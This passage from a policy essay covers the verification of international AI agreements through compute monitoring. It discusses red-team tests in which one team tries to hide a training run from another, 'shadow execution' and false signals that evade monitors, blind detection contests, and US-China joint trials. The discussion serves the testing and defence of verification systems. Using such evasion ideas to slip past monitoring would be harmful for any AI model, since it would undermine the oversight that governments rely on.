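| A successful attack | The builders learn about it and fix the flaw | The opponent keeps it secret and uses it |

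A red team (people hired or appointed to attack a system) can close part of this gap. A successful attack proves that the system has a flaw, but a failed one shows only that this team didn't find one in the time it had. If Lucid's system passed, it would reach about level 6 on NASA's scale against an owner with roughly the red team's skills, but it would still be at a much lower level against a state.

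The United States tested nuclear evasion by attempting it itself. In 1964, as part of a research programme called Project Vela, it set off a 5.3-kiloton explosion in a salt dome in Mississippi. Two years later, it set off a 0.38-kiloton explosion in the cavity left by the first. The cavity muffled the second explosion, making its seismic signal about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. This gave treaty designers a measurement of how much a cheat could gain, and a reason to look for large cavities.

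Amodo Design cites Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as inspirations. Vela is the more urgent model for AI because governments and companies can test evasion on their own data centres without waiting for a rival to agree. For example, a developer could have one team try to hide a training run from another and publish the size of any run that went unnoticed.

### Contests, shared testbeds and joint trials

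Researchers broadly agree that verification systems need to be tested under more attacks. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists open questions from the May workshop, including which benchmarks, datasets and red-team methods would show whether a system is secure. The organisers wanted tests against evasion, false signals and "shadow execution", and asked how to design systems that fail visibly, since a monitor that breaks without anyone noticing can be worse than none.

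*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a reference design and invites critics to attack it on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. This order is sensible because correcting a drawing takes very little work. But attacking a design on paper can't reveal a badly fitted cable or a bug in a network card.

A shared testbed would let several teams try their methods on the same machines and against the same attackers. Lucid designed its testbed so that others can change the claims and equipment, and it plans to publish its attack methods. A blind contest would be particularly informative. Each day for 100 days, a host could flip a coin to decide whether to hide a training job, and the verifier would have to say which days had one. Even if the verifier raised no false alarms on the 50 or so honest days, its true false alarm rate could still be 6%, which would mean 60 false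 alarms a day across 1,000 sites. The contest would have to run much longer, or on many machines at once, before a treaty body could rely on the result.

In a joint trial by the United States and China, engineers on each side would attack equipment that the other side wants to rely on, which can't happen in a domestic contest. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, discusses how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. It divides the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and calls for more testing and for talks with governments and companies before anyone settles on an arrangement.

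Such a trial could test a simple claim. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement under which each country declares in advance any training run above a certain size on the chips it covers. Engineers could test this by starting a few runs of known size at a shared site, declaring only some of them, and checking which ones the other side's instruments detected. They could use public data and an open model, so neither country would risk its secrets.

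Even a modest trial would need a diplomatic channel. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit to start talks on AI safety, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that the wider rivalry leaves the talks vulnerable to disputes over intent, access, verification and security. China also has doubts about Western equipment. Free Times traces some of these doubts to 2025, when US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

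### Who would pay, and whether it is worth it

The field is small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 people attended a multi-day workshop to plan verification for future treaties. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, initiated the workshop. Much of the money on offer is for research proposals and new teams. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists small research grants, an incubator run by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and a call for proposals from the Institute for Progress that pays each winner $10,000 and helps them find funding and staff. At $30,000 each, the 16 chips in Lucid's testbed would cost $480,000, excluding the cost of engineers and attackers.

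Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want the US government to speed up this work so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. They list it among policies that should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks they fear never arise. Verification technology fits that description fairly well because developers and their customers can use some of it anyway. In the same list, they recommend extending America's lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. These aims may conflict, since a US government that expects a lasting lead would have less reason to accept monitoring.

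Some sceptics doubt there will be a treaty to verify. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira talks to Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI and interviewed arms control negotiators. Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI disaster. He also says the United States does not yet have technology that could reliably confirm that China had stopped.

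The Senate is less of an obstacle to a joint trial than to a treaty. The two governments carried out the 1988 experiment under an ordinary agreement, two years before the Senate approved the treaty. If Harris is right about a sudden emergency deal, the case for testing equipment now is stronger, because an 18-month pilot that began after the disaster would finish too late.

Leaders who wanted a deal before the verification equipment was ready would have to use cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would then allow the data centres to reopen. On this view, better technology makes an agreement less disruptive,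 and so more likely, but countries could reach one without it. Waiting for the tools would cause considerable disruption, since the shutdown would also cut off the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use those data centres for permitted work.
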